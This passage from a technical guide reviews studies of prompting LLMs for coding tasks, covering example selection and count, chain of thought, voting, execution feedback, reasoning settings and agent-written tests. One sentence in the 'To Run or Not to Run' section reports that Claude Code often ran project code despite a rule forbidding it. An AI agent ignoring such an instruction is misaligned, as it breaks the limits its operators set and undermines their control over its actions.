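Gao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?*, studied the selection, order and number of examples separately. They used Codex and checked some findings on GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. On short Java methods with bugs, four random examples gave 9.95% exact fixes, compared with 29.93% for examples chosen by the best of three embedding models and 30.45% for those chosen by BM25. The differences were much smaller on short Python snippets, where random examples gave 16.00%, BM25 gave 18.53%, and the embedding models hardly beat random choice.

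A lookup needs a pool of solved cases, which a new project may not have. For a fixed set of examples, Gao and colleagues found that variety helped. They divided a pool into four clusters of similar cases and took one case from each. On one collection of Java comments, this reduced the gap between the best and worst sets of examples from about 2.5 BLEU points to 0.6. But Nashid and colleagues found that using one example for each of eight kinds of assertion did no better than using eight random examples.

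The order of the examples mattered less than their selection. Putting the most similar example last gave the best result in 17 of Gao and colleagues' 27 comparisons. With BM25 on the short Java methods, the score was 30.95% with that example last and 29.80% with it first, a difference of 23 fixes in 2,000. On the Python snippets, putting it last gave the fewest exact matches of the three orders tested. Putting the most similar example last is a reasonable default, but developers shouldn't expect it to help much.

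Gao and colleagues then varied the number of examples from 1 to 64. Four were enough for about 95–98% of the best score on each task. Bug fixing improved up to 32 examples and dropped sharply at 64, probably because long examples had to be shortened to fit the model's limit of about 8,000 tokens. At 64, this affected more than 80% of the bug-fixing examples and removed 44% of their text. The Python examples were short enough to stay whole, and their scores levelled off without dropping. Context windows are now far larger, so this problem is mostly gone.

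For generating code comments, the similarity of the examples mattered more than their number. In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Summarizers*, ten random examples gave a BLEU score of 33.4 out of 100 on a large Java dataset, while a single similar example gave 39.2. Ten similar examples gave 64.5 when chosen with the keyword lookup and 65.9 when chosen with embeddings. A score above 60 is suspiciously high for comments, since two developers would rarely describe the same method in nearly the same words.

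### Fourteen techniques on ten tasks

The broadest comparison of examples with other techniques comes from Santana Junior and colleagues in 2025. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on about 390 cases for each of ten tasks. The baseline was a simple instruction. They wrote each of the fourteen techniques in ten different wordings, so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrasing. The table compares the baseline with the best technique, averaged over the four models:

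| Task | Measure | Plain prompt | Best technique | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Accuracy | 66.22 | Step-by-step analysis of parts | 73.66 |
| Finding duplicate code | F1 | 66.03 | Similar examples | 68.60 |
| Predicting the exception type | Accuracy | 78.16 | Similar examples | 82.50 |
| Questions about code | Accuracy | 50.99 | Choosing the most consistent of several answers | 55.67 |
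| Translation | CodeBLEU | 30.19 | Similar examples | 42.08 |
| Bug fixing | CodeBLEU | 36.26 | Examples the model invents | 36.02 |
| Writing mutants | BLEU | 67.98 | Similar examples | 69.93 |
| Assertion generation | BLEU | 25.24 | Similar examples | 65.44 |
| Summarisation | BLEU | 4.16 | Examples the model invents | 4.15 |
| Code generation | CodeBLEU | 23.18 | Choosing the most consistent of several answers | 24.44 |

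Using similar examples was the best technique on five tasks, but the gain was large only on assertions and translation. The researchers chose the sample sizes for a margin of error of about five points, so the smaller gains could easily be chance. Some techniques lowered scores sharply. Tree of thought, which has the model explore several lines of reasoning, scored 0.92 on assertions and 13.39 on translation.

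Averaged over the models, no technique beat the plain prompt on bug fixing. A repaired method is mostly a copy of the faulty one, which is already in the prompt, so examples add less information about its form. Even so, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama each did best with examples they had invented themselves, and only o3-mini did best with the plain prompt.

o3-mini, the only reasoning model, behaved differently from the others on most tasks. It did best with a role prompt on defect detection, questions about code, and mutants. Similar examples still worked best for it on assertions, translation, and duplicate code, but they were its worst technique for code generation. That last result is uncertain because the paper's lists of worst techniques conflict on several tasks.

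Santana Junior and colleagues also looked at why some techniques did better than others. Longer prompts tended to score lower and prompts with a richer vocabulary tended to score higher, but the techniques differ in much more than wording, so these correlations aren't a good reason to vary a prompt's vocabulary. When asked why the best technique had beaten the worst, the models most often mentioned structured guidance and relevant examples. These answers are guesses, which the researchers didn't test by adding or removing those features.

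Similar examples made prompts longer but often made responses faster. Techniques that generate several answers or revise an answer repeatedly took the most time.

### What the gain consists of

The jump on assertions from 25.24 to 65.44 looks like a large gain in skill, but much of it probably comes from format. Santana Junior and colleagues and Nashid and colleagues both took their tests from Watson and colleagues' collection. One of its reference answers is `org.junit.Assert.assertNotNull(logManager)`. Most developers would leave out the package name and write `assertNotNull(logManager)`, which does the same thing. Every sequence of tokens in the short version also occurs in the long one, so it loses points only for length. Counting punctuation, the short version has four tokens and the reference has ten, and BLEU's penalty is

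exp(1 − 10/4) ≈ 0.22

A correct assertion would therefore score 22 out of 100, and one example in the prompt is enough to show the model that it should include the package name. The collection has other oddities, such as the extra brackets in `assertTrue(((list.size()) > 0))`. Santana Junior and colleagues' scoring may have added to the effect, because when a model left out the markers around its answer, they scored the whole reply, including any explanation. They don't report how much of the gain came from these details.

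Similar examples must do more than show the model the expected format, because in Nashid and colleagues' experiment eight random examples also showed the format, and similar ones added 26 points. Similar examples also helped the model choose the right kind of assertion, such as `assertNull` or `assertTrue`, which it did in 89% of cases, compared with 74% with eight random examples.

Some of that second gain may come from near-duplicates, solved cases so close to the new one that the model can copy the answer with few or no changes. In Nashid and colleagues' example, the lookup for a test of a program called JSoar found another JSoar test, so the pool and the test set contained code from the same projects. Santana Junior and colleagues searched the whole dataset except the case being solved, which could also include near-duplicates, and they didn't measure how common these were.

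Gao and colleagues' results on comments also suggest copying. On one Java collection, replacing random examples with similar ones raised BLEU only from 19.64 to 22.35. On another, it raised BLEU from 17.29 to 36.96. The second collection repeated cases between its training and test data, and the researchers removed them, which shrank the test set by about a quarter. Near-duplicates could have remained, which would explain why choosing similar examples helped so much more there. The researchers also tried choosing examples whose answers resembled the correct answer. This raised the score on both collections further, but it is impossible in practice because the correct answer is unknown.

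The model could adapt an example as well as copy it. In the JSoar illustration, the retrieved example ended in `assertNull`. The Codex model kept the package name and layout but correctly changed the check to `assertNotNull` to fit the new test. The researchers chose this one case as an illustration, so it shows that adaptation happens but not how often.

The model may also have memorized the answers during training. *Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* describes a system that also retrieves similar assertions, but its developers fine-tuned a smaller model instead of prompting a very large one, mainly because they were concerned about data leakage. They cite the 44.41% that Nashid and colleagues got with one example as evidence that more retrieved examples help. But that example was chosen at random, so comparing it with six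 similar ones doesn't separate the effect of having more examples from the effect of having similar ones.

Near-duplicates inflate a benchmark score, but they can be useful at work. A developer who adds the fortieth test of a booking system wants it to resemble the other 39. The same lookup would help less with the first test of a new module. To find out which kind of gain it is getting, a team can run the same cases in four ways:

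1. with a written description of the format and no examples;
2. with a few random examples from the project;
3. with similar examples;
4. by copying the answer of the most similar case, without using a model.

If the written description does as well as the random examples, the examples were only showing the format. If copying does almost as well as prompting with similar examples, the model is adding little. The most convincing evidence for using similar examples would be that they clearly beat both random examples and copying when the tests are run.

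### How many examples to include

Models can now read hundreds of examples at once, so researchers have tested whether more keep helping. Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025), in *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, ran 90,000 translations between six programming languages with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 randomly chosen examples. They call their main measure pass@1, but it is the share of translations that compiled, whether or not they worked. In percent:

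| Model | No examples | 25 examples | 625 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.8 | 61.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 55.1 | 55.9 | 54.8 |

All three models peaked between 5 and 25 examples. Each figure is based on 6,000 translations, so the rise and fall for the first two models is too large to be chance, but the changes for Flash Lite could be. Compiling is a weak test of a translation. Across the experiment, about 97% of the translations from C# to C++ compiled, but only 22% gave the right output. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also counted fully correct translations, and these too fell from their peak for all three models as the number of examples grew, while runtime errors and wrong results became more common.

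For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a translation with 625 examples cost about 21 times as much as one with 25. The study used randomly chosen examples, so its results don't show what would happen with 625 relevant ones, though few teams would have that many for one request.

Adding more examples can make some models worse, but not all. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models classify software requirements as functional (what a system should do) or non-functional (qualities such as speed or security). They added up to 160 examples, taking them from each class in turn so that the rarer class was still represented. On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B performed best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, got worse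 from the start.

Choosing examples by TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, worked better than choosing them by embeddings for almost all the models. With the best number of examples for each, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 score of 95% on the smaller dataset, one point above the best fine-tuned model. Tang and colleagues chose the number of examples using results on the same dataset, so the one-point lead is weak evidence. Their task was classification, and a slight drop there doesn't imply that extra examples would make a program fail.

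The best number of examples probably depends on how much the model still has to learn from them. A single example can show that the expected value comes first. A task with 40 labels needs more, and Tang and colleagues cite work in which scores on tasks with many labels kept rising with hundreds of examples. On De Wynter's formal tasks, where the models had to infer the rules mostly from the examples, performance peaked at 50 to 100. For everyday code, one or two examples are a sensible start and about five a reasonable limit, unless a test on the team's own cases supports more.

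### When examples make code worse

Overlap scores can hide harm as well as exaggerate gains. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, ran the tests for 230 Java and 230 Python functions. They compared prompts with no examples, the same three examples every time, and three similar examples found by embedding. They also varied the system prompt from a basic instruction to a detailed one with rules about the signature, invalid inputs, reasoning and edge cases. For Java, the percentage of functions that passed all their tests was:

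| Model and system prompt | No examples | Three fixed examples | Three similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, basic | 39.57 | 14.35 | 26.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, detailed | 40.00 | 29.57 | 39.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, basic | 37.39 | 6.96 | 17.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, detailed | 39.57 | 27.83 | 34.35 |

With the basic prompt, three fixed examples reduced the number of functions GPT-OSS-20B got right from 91 to 33. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost even more, while the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost only three points. Python scores barely changed. GPT-OSS-20B scored 20.87% both without examples and with similar ones, and 22.17% with fixed ones.

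Adding a rule to strictly follow the signature and output type in the task raised GPT-OSS-20B's score with similar examples from 26.09% to 36.96%. So the examples had probably led the model to write functions with the wrong signature or output type, which the tests rejected. Unlike the assertion studies, this one took its similar examples from a different dataset than its test problems, so the examples could be about the right subject but show the wrong conventions. This would also explain why the examples lowered scores more in Java, where a program won't compile if its types don't fit the surrounding code.

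The detailed prompt removed most of the harm from similar examples but produced little benefit. The best case was GPT-OSS-20B with random sampling, which scored 44.78% with similar examples and 42.61% without them, a difference of five functions. A team that uses examples from elsewhere should at least specify which parts to ignore, for instance with "Use the signature given in the task, even if the examples use a different one."

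Cheng and Mastropaolo tested only small open models, and the Qwen models date from 2024. Results on stronger models are less dramatic but also give little reason to add examples to ordinary coding prompts. Examples helped only slightly in the esoteric languages and in Hu and colleagues' code generation tests, and Anthropic cut its tool-use examples for its newest models. None of these tests measured how well a model follows one team's habits, which is where examples can help most.

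### Examples of a house style

Newer models know how to write a unit test and usually follow a clear instruction about its format. They can't know that a team names its tests in a particular way or builds its test data with its own helper functions. Such habits are tedious to describe and easy to show:

```
Write a test for booking seats again after a cancellation.
Follow these tests for style only, and use whatever assertion
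the new behavior needs.
```

@Test
void freesSeats_whenCustomerCancelsSome() {
    Room room = roomWith(10, booked(3));
    room.cancel(2);
    assertThat(room.freeSeats()).isEqualTo(9);
}

@Test
void throws_whenCustomerCancelsTooMany() {
    Room room = roomWith(10, booked(3));
    assertThatThrownBy(() -> room.cancel(4))
        .isInstanceOf(IllegalArgumentException.class);
}
```

The examples give the model the naming pattern, the helpers `roomWith` and `booked`, and the team's preferred assertion style. A description of all this would be longer than the examples and could easily leave out a detail.

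The same applies to comments. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), a review of research on prompting for code summaries, cites reports that summaries written without examples often miss a project's own terminology. It also notes that most studies in the field rely on overlap scores, so there is stronger evidence that examples make summaries resemble the originals than that examples make summaries more useful to readers.

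Examples are also useful when a project breaks a common convention. If its `assertEquals` takes the actual value before the expected one, the prompt should state that rule and illustrate it with an example in which the two values are easy to tell apart. Without the rule, the model might treat the unusual order as a mistake.

The second test in the prompt above keeps the model from using only one kind of assertion. If every example checks a number with `isEqualTo`, the model may do the same in a test that should expect an exception. Examples chosen for similarity carry a higher risk, because the lookup finds cases that resemble each other. A project whose old tests check only return values can therefore get more tests that miss the same side effects. For finding missing tests or proposing a design, it is better to leave examples out of the first attempt and add them later to adjust the style.

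A developer using a coding agent often doesn't need to paste examples. The developer can write "Follow the style of the cancellation tests in `RoomTest.java`", and the agent will open the file and use those tests as worked examples. These examples also stay current when the team changes its style. Naming particular tests helps because an old file may contain several styles, and the agent could follow one the team no longer wants.

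A separate lookup makes more sense for a tool that sends thousands of short requests, such as one that writes a comment for every method in a codebase. BM25 is a good first choice because it needs little computation and roughly matched or beat embeddings in most of these comparisons. The tool should put its fixed instructions before the retrieved examples so that the server can reuse its computation for the instructions.

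## Asking for reasoning steps and returning test results

Worked examples show a model the answers to other problems. A developer can also ask the model to do more work on the current problem by writing out intermediate steps, reviewing its first answer, or producing several answers to choose from. Unlike these requests, running the model's code and returning the errors gives it new information, although errors from a wrong test are misleading.

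### Steps, self-criticism and voting

A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For the missing assertion, it could be one extra sentence:

```
Before writing the assertion, give the values of capacity and booked
after each line of the test.
```

The model might write that `capacity` is 10 and `booked` is 0 after the first line, that `booked` is 3 after the second, and that 10 − 3 = 7. These lines then become part of the text from which it predicts the assertion. Let F be the prompt, R the steps and A the answer. The probability of A is an average over all the steps the model could have written:

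p(A | F) = Σ_R p(R | F) × p(A | F, R)

Asking for reasoning steps helps if the model usually writes correct steps and if correct steps make the right answer more likely. A wrong step, such as "three seats are now free" when that is false, makes a wrong answer more likely.

*Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) surveys ways to adapt these prompts to code, including prompts that ask for a plan first, follow the structure of a program, or divide a problem into modules. Small models tend to gain less. According to *SEER* (2025), they typically can't learn a reasoning process from a prompt alone, so researchers have fine-tuned them on reasoning written by larger models.

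Self-criticism means prompting the model a second time to find and correct errors in its first answer. This can catch a forgotten requirement but is less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because the model reviews the answer with the same knowledge that produced it.

Voting, also called self-consistency, means sampling several chains of steps and keeping the most common final answer. It approximates the sum above, since an answer that many chains lead to has a high total probability. Voting reduces random errors but reinforces a mistake that most samples share. If each of five independent samples has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance and the wrong samples all agree, the majority is right only about 32% of the time.

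Voting works best for short answers, such as the 7 in the assertion. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a voting tool has to compare what they do. CodeT, an older method, generates many programs and tests, then favors programs that behave alike and pass the tests. In Santana Junior and colleagues' comparison, choosing the most consistent answer improved code generation by only about one CodeBLEU point.

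### A repair, from failing test to corrected code

Execution feedback means running the model's code or tests and returning the results. Suppose a model receives the request for `cancel` and writes this:

```
void cancel(int seats) {
    booked -= seats;
    if (booked < 0) {
        throw new IllegalArgumentException("Too many seats");
    }
}
```

It looks reasonable, and it does throw the exception. The request also said that a rejected cancellation changes nothing, which this test checks:

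```
@Test
void rejectsCancellingTooManySeats() {
    Room room = new Room(10);
    room.book(3);
    assertThrows(IllegalArgumentException.class,
        () -> room.cancel(4));
    assertEquals(7, room.freeSeats());
}
```

The test fails on its last line, and the agent adds the message to the prompt:

```
rejectsCancellingTooManySeats
expected: <7> but was: <11>
```

Eleven free seats in a ten-seat room means that `booked` is −1, so the method must have subtracted before it checked. The model reverses the order:

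```
void cancel(int seats) {
    if (seats > booked) {
        throw new IllegalArgumentException("Too many seats");
    }
    booked -= seats;
}
```

The test now passes and the loop ends, but `cancel(-2)` still books two more seats. The loop removes only the errors that a test detects, and no test uses a negative number.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, write one round of this loop as

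C′ = M(C, x, y, ŷ)

where M is the model, C the faulty program, x the test's input, y the expected output, ŷ the actual output and C′ the revised program. They first measured the loop with correct tests, on four models from 2024. On a version of MBPP with 35 times as many tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.0% of the problems at the first attempt. After two rounds it reached 83.3% with feedback that only labelled the program right or wrong, and 86.0% with detailed feedback. GPT-4o went from 76.5% to 81.2% and 83.1%. Developers rarely have a complete set of correct tests before the code exists, so these gains are close to the best case for such models.

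### Eleven techniques on GPT-4o and o1-mini

By 2024 researchers had built many prompting techniques around GPT-3.5, and newer models with a plain prompt often beat them. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reran eleven published approaches to code generation, translation and summarisation on GPT-4o and on o1-mini, an early reasoning model. They averaged three runs of each.

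For code generation they used HumanEval's 164 problems. Three of the approaches run code. AgentCoder has one model role that writes tests, another that writes the program, and an executor that returns the results. Self-collaboration divides the work between an analyst, a coder and a tester. LDB splits a program into small blocks and shows the model the value of each variable after every block. The researchers also ran these three without the feedback and repeated attempts. The table shows pass@1 in percent:

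| Approach | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, no feedback | o1-mini | o1-mini, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 90.4 | – | 93.9 | – |
| Chain of thought | 91.5 | – | 94.1 | – |
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 87.8 | 95.1 | 89.6 |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9 | 90.2 | 95.7 | 94.1 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 91.5 | 96.3 | 94.4 |

Without the feedback loop, AgentCoder's roles and instructions did worse than a plain prompt, so its entire gain came from the feedback. Feedback also accounts for about three of the four points LDB gained with GPT-4o.

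Wang, Sun and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on o1-mini with reasoning steps written by GPT-4o, because OpenAI blocked requests for o1-mini's own reasoning. The steps made no significant difference. This shows that o1-mini didn't need another model's steps, but not what its own would have added.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. HumanEval is nearly saturated, and one problem is worth 0.6 points. The plain prompt left GPT-4o with about 16 unsolved problems. Chain of thought gained it about two problems and AgentCoder about ten. On o1-mini, the best technique gained about four problems. Formatting mattered as much for that model, since nearly 40% of its wrong answers to the plain prompt, or about four problems, failed because the scoring tools couldn't process their format. GPT-4o had no such failures.

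For translation, the researchers used 568 matched functions in Java and Python and measured the percentage of test cases passed:

| Approach | Java to Python, GPT-4o | Java to Python, o1-mini | Python to Java, GPT-4o | Python to Java, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 94.7 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| One worked example | 94.4 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| Summarise first, then translate | 94.1 | 94.3 | 66.0 | 9.9 |
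| UniTrans | 94.9 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 68.2 |
| LostinTransl | 97.1 | 97.8 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The zero is a format failure, because GPT-4o tended to write a whole Java class where the tests needed a single function. One example in the prompt fixed most of this.

UniTrans and LostinTransl both repair translations after running them, but they use different tests. UniTrans has the model write tests for the translated program, puts them in the prompt, and runs them. A manual check found some of these tests incomplete or faulty. On o1-mini, UniTrans did worse than a prompt with a single example in both translation directions. Removing the repair rounds lowered its Python-to-Java score further, from 68.2% to 54.8%, so the faulty tests in the first prompt probably caused the harm and the repairs undid part of it. LostinTransl takes its feedback from the dataset's own tests, which also determine its score,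 so its lead shows how well a model does when it can see its results on the scoring tests and try again.

For summaries, the researchers had a language model rate comments on 250 functions per language on a scale of 1 to 5, because overlap scores agree poorly with human ratings. In both languages, all five techniques raised GPT-4o's average rating and lowered o1-mini's. On Python, self-criticism produced the largest increase for GPT-4o, from 3.71 to 4.46, and the largest decrease for o1-mini, from 4.12 to 3.71. But a model may give higher ratings to longer or more elaborate comments, so these ratings are weak evidence that developers would find the summaries more useful.

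The techniques also slowed o1-mini down. It took 6.5 seconds to translate a function from Java to Python with a plain prompt and 91 seconds with LostinTransl. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o was 16.67% on problems that took it five or more reasoning steps and 2.89% on the others. One of the longer problems asks for the smallest path through a grid of numbers. GPT-4o tried paths one by one and ran out of time, even with Self-collaboration or LDB, while o1-mini found an efficient algorithm with the plain prompt.

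### Step-by-step prompts for writing tests

A larger study from the same period examined whole test files. In *Prompt Engineering in LLMs for Automated Unit Test Generation*, Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2024) asked for JUnit tests of 690 Java classes, 30 times with each of five prompts. The final version appeared in a journal in March 2026, but the models it tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) were all released in 2022 or 2023.

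The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to list the public methods, write a basic test for each, identify edge cases and exceptions, write tests for those, and merge everything into one file. A "tree of thought" prompt asked the model to imagine three testing experts who compare their proposals, with any expert who notices a mistake leaving the discussion. A combined prompt had the three experts follow the listed steps. For GPT-3.5, the share of attempts that produced a test file that compiled, calculated from the study's raw counts, was:

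| Prompt | Defects4J, 477 classes (%) | SF110, 182 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.6 | 23.2 |
| One worked example | 8.7 | 16.4 |
| Chain of thought | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Three experts | 8.9 | 15.9 |
| Three experts following the steps | 26.5 | 37.7 |

Neither the steps nor the experts helped much alone, but combining them clearly helped GPT-3.5 on both collections. The benefit didn't carry over well to GPT-4, which the researchers could afford to run on only 31 classes. There, 7.4% of its attempts compiled with the plain prompt, 11.1% with chain of thought and 10.0% with the combination. *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (2026) also describes the evidence on chain of thought for test generation as mixed.

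Even with the best prompt, the models produced compiling tests far less often than EvoSuite, an older test generator, which did so in 76% of its attempts on Defects4J and in all of them on SF110. Most of the models' compile errors were references to classes, methods or variables that the compiler couldn't find. Ouédraogo and colleagues didn't return these errors to the models or add missing imports. A compiler message names the missing symbol and the line, so one round of feedback would have addressed this weakness more directly than asking the model to imagine a panel of experts.

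### Reasoning as a model setting

Developers now control how much a reasoning model reasons mainly through a setting. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, measured its effect on Qwen3-32B, an open model with an official switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. They ran 866 Python tasks five times in each mode:

| Tasks | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Runs with a significant gain |
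|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro, 164 problems | 71.1 | 76.5 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro, 374 problems | 68.1 | 69.5 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy, 328 real bugs | 3.5 | 7.9 | 4 of 5 |

Reasoning more than doubled the number of bugs fixed, from about 11 to about 26 of 328. The steps were mostly about finding the fault and planning the repair, which a model can't easily skip when fixing a bug. In the two Pro benchmarks, a model solves a familiar problem and then writes a harder function that calls the solution. On MBPP Pro, the model wrote a median of more than 2,000 reasoning tokens per task, but the gain could be due to chance.

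Much of this reasoning may be unnecessary. On one problem, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before giving a correct 12-line function, which it had already written in full within the reasoning. Huang, Pang and colleagues cut stored reasoning in half and had the model write an answer from the first half, with its own reasoning turned off. For four models, they found no significant drop in correctness on any of the three benchmarks compared with using the full reasoning. They corrected for making 180 comparisons, so they could have missed a small drop. Stopping the reasoning once code appeared, or once the text began to repeat, did no better than cutting it at a fixed fraction.

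Long reasoning can also prevent an answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) examines cases where a model uses up its output budget on reasoning and never writes the code. If a model returns nothing for a difficult task, a developer should check the output limit before rewording the prompt.

A higher effort setting can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and it helped GPT-5.1 only a little on CL-bench. For ordinary coding requests, though, the setting has largely replaced "think step by step". Khojah and colleagues found no significant benefit from that phrase even on GPT-4o. None of these studies compared several effort levels with several wordings on the same tasks, so a team that pays for high effort should test whether its tasks need it.

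Asking for particular steps can still help. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) introduces DeskCheck, an agent workflow that requires the model to trace through code at four stages: finding the fault, repairing it, auditing the repair and validating it. The researchers removed these reasoning steps and then restored them one stage at a time, testing each version on a subset of SWE-bench Pro with the model MiniMax-M3. All versions could still write and run tests. With no required reasoning, the success rate was 53%, the same as Mini-SWE-Agent's. It rose to 56%, 58%, 61% and 68% as each stage was restored.

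The largest gain came at the validation stage, where the model had to work out inputs and expected outputs before writing tests. That stage was always restored last, so its effect may depend on the others, and the result covers only one model. Still, it suggests that telling a model what to reason about, and when, is more useful than just asking it to reason.

### How much current agents gain from running code

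The HumanEval results suggest that feedback matters more than anything else in the prompt. On real issues, newer agents have gained much less from it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave three agents 200 issues from two versions of SWE-bench, with different rules about running code. The table shows the percentage solved under the two extremes:

| Agent and model | Issues | Running project code forbidden | No restriction |
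|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 from SWE-bench Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex agent, GPT-5.2 | 100 from SWE-bench Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex agent, GPT-5.2 | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 from SWE-bench Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 14 |

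The average gap for the two commercial agents was 1.25 points. Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long when it did not run code, but the Codex agent saved little.

The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. On the Verified issues, 15 of Claude Code's 100 results changed between the two conditions, so its 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 7.6 points. Claude Code also broke the rule fairly often, so the researchers repeated that test with the commands blocked, and it solved 63 issues instead of 67.

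Memorisation is a bigger concern, because a model that has memorised a fix can produce it without a test. Lin, Zhu and colleagues compared the patches from both conditions and found that only 24% of Claude Code's and 1% of the Codex agent's were identical, so the agents weren't reproducing fixes word for word. They could still have memorised where a fault was and roughly how the project fixed it. OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out, but the benchmark's fixes were on GitHub before its release, and the agent solved too few issues to show much either way.

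The agents' own tests contributed to the failures because they could pass when the fix was wrong. Lin, Zhu and colleagues examined issues that an agent failed to resolve in both conditions and for which it had run tests after editing. The tests the agent chose passed at least once in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all 52 for the Codex agent, although the official tests failed. When an agent misunderstands an issue, a test based on that misunderstanding will pass a fix that is based on it too.

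Writing more tests doesn't necessarily help either. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed the prompt of Mini-SWE-Agent to encourage or discourage new test files, and ran it on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues:

| Model | Change to the prompt | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
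|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 issues with the original prompt but for most issues with the new one. It then solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. None of the changes in the table's totals is statistically significant, although Kimi's margin of error includes a loss of up to 6.4 points. The agents could still run a project's existing tests, so the experiment measures only the value of writing new tests.

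Many of these files did little testing. For all five models whose files the researchers examined, lines that printed a value outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such lines and five assertions on the issues it solved. Printing values is a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, but the model then has to judge whether the output is right. *SWE Atlas* reports that when the task is to write tests, better models write fewer and more precise ones.

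Running code can still help. It helped agents far more in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where they often couldn't predict what a program would do. A small bug in a popular Python project is close to the opposite case. An agent is likely to gain most from running code when the result is hard to work out by reading, as with a private library, a long calculation or a change that affects many callers.

### When the feedback is wrong

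A generated test can mislead a model in two ways, as *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) explains. It may miss the bug, so that faulty code passes and the repair stops too early. Or it may expect the wrong output, so that the model changes code that was already correct. In the running example, a model might write a test that books three seats, cancels two and expects eight to be free, when the right answer is nine. The failure message, `expected: <8> but was: <9>`, looks like one from a correct test.

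The share of test failures that are false alarms depends on how many programs are already correct. Suppose that 20% of generated tests expect a wrong value and always fail, and that the rest catch half of all faulty programs. If 90% of the programs are correct, 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all programs are correct but fail their test, and 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 6% are faulty and fail. Three out of four failures are then false alarms. If only 30% of the programs are correct, these figures become 6% and 42%, and one failure in eight is a false alarm.

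This fits what Chen, Tao and colleagues found when models wrote their own tests. Repair based on these tests did little to improve the code on the easy problems of HumanEval and MBPP, but it showed some promise on harder contest problems. Generated tests are probably also wrong more often for hard problems, which would reduce the advantage. The models did better on both kinds of problem when the researchers showed them variables' values during a run and left out the unreliable test's result.

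*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* recommends accepting an edit only if the new code passes the test that failed before. This blocks edits that achieve nothing, but if the test is wrong, it accepts an edit that breaks the code to satisfy the test. An agent should therefore also rerun the tests that passed earlier and keep a change only if they still pass. Voting can help check a test's expected value. For example, if a model calculates the number of free seats from the request five times and four of the answers are nine, a test that expects eight is probably wrong.

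The expected value should still come from the request, not from the code under test. For the cancellation feature, a developer could add this to the prompt:

```
Before writing each test, work out the expected result from my
request, not from the code, and show the calculation. Run all the
Room tests after each change. If a test fails, decide first whether
the code or the test contradicts the request. Don't change an
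existing test without asking me.
```

The calculations also make the tests quick to review. A developer can check that 10 − 3 + 2 is 9, and can correct a wrong expectation before the agent spends an hour trying to satisfy it.

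## Giving a coding agent project guidance and procedures

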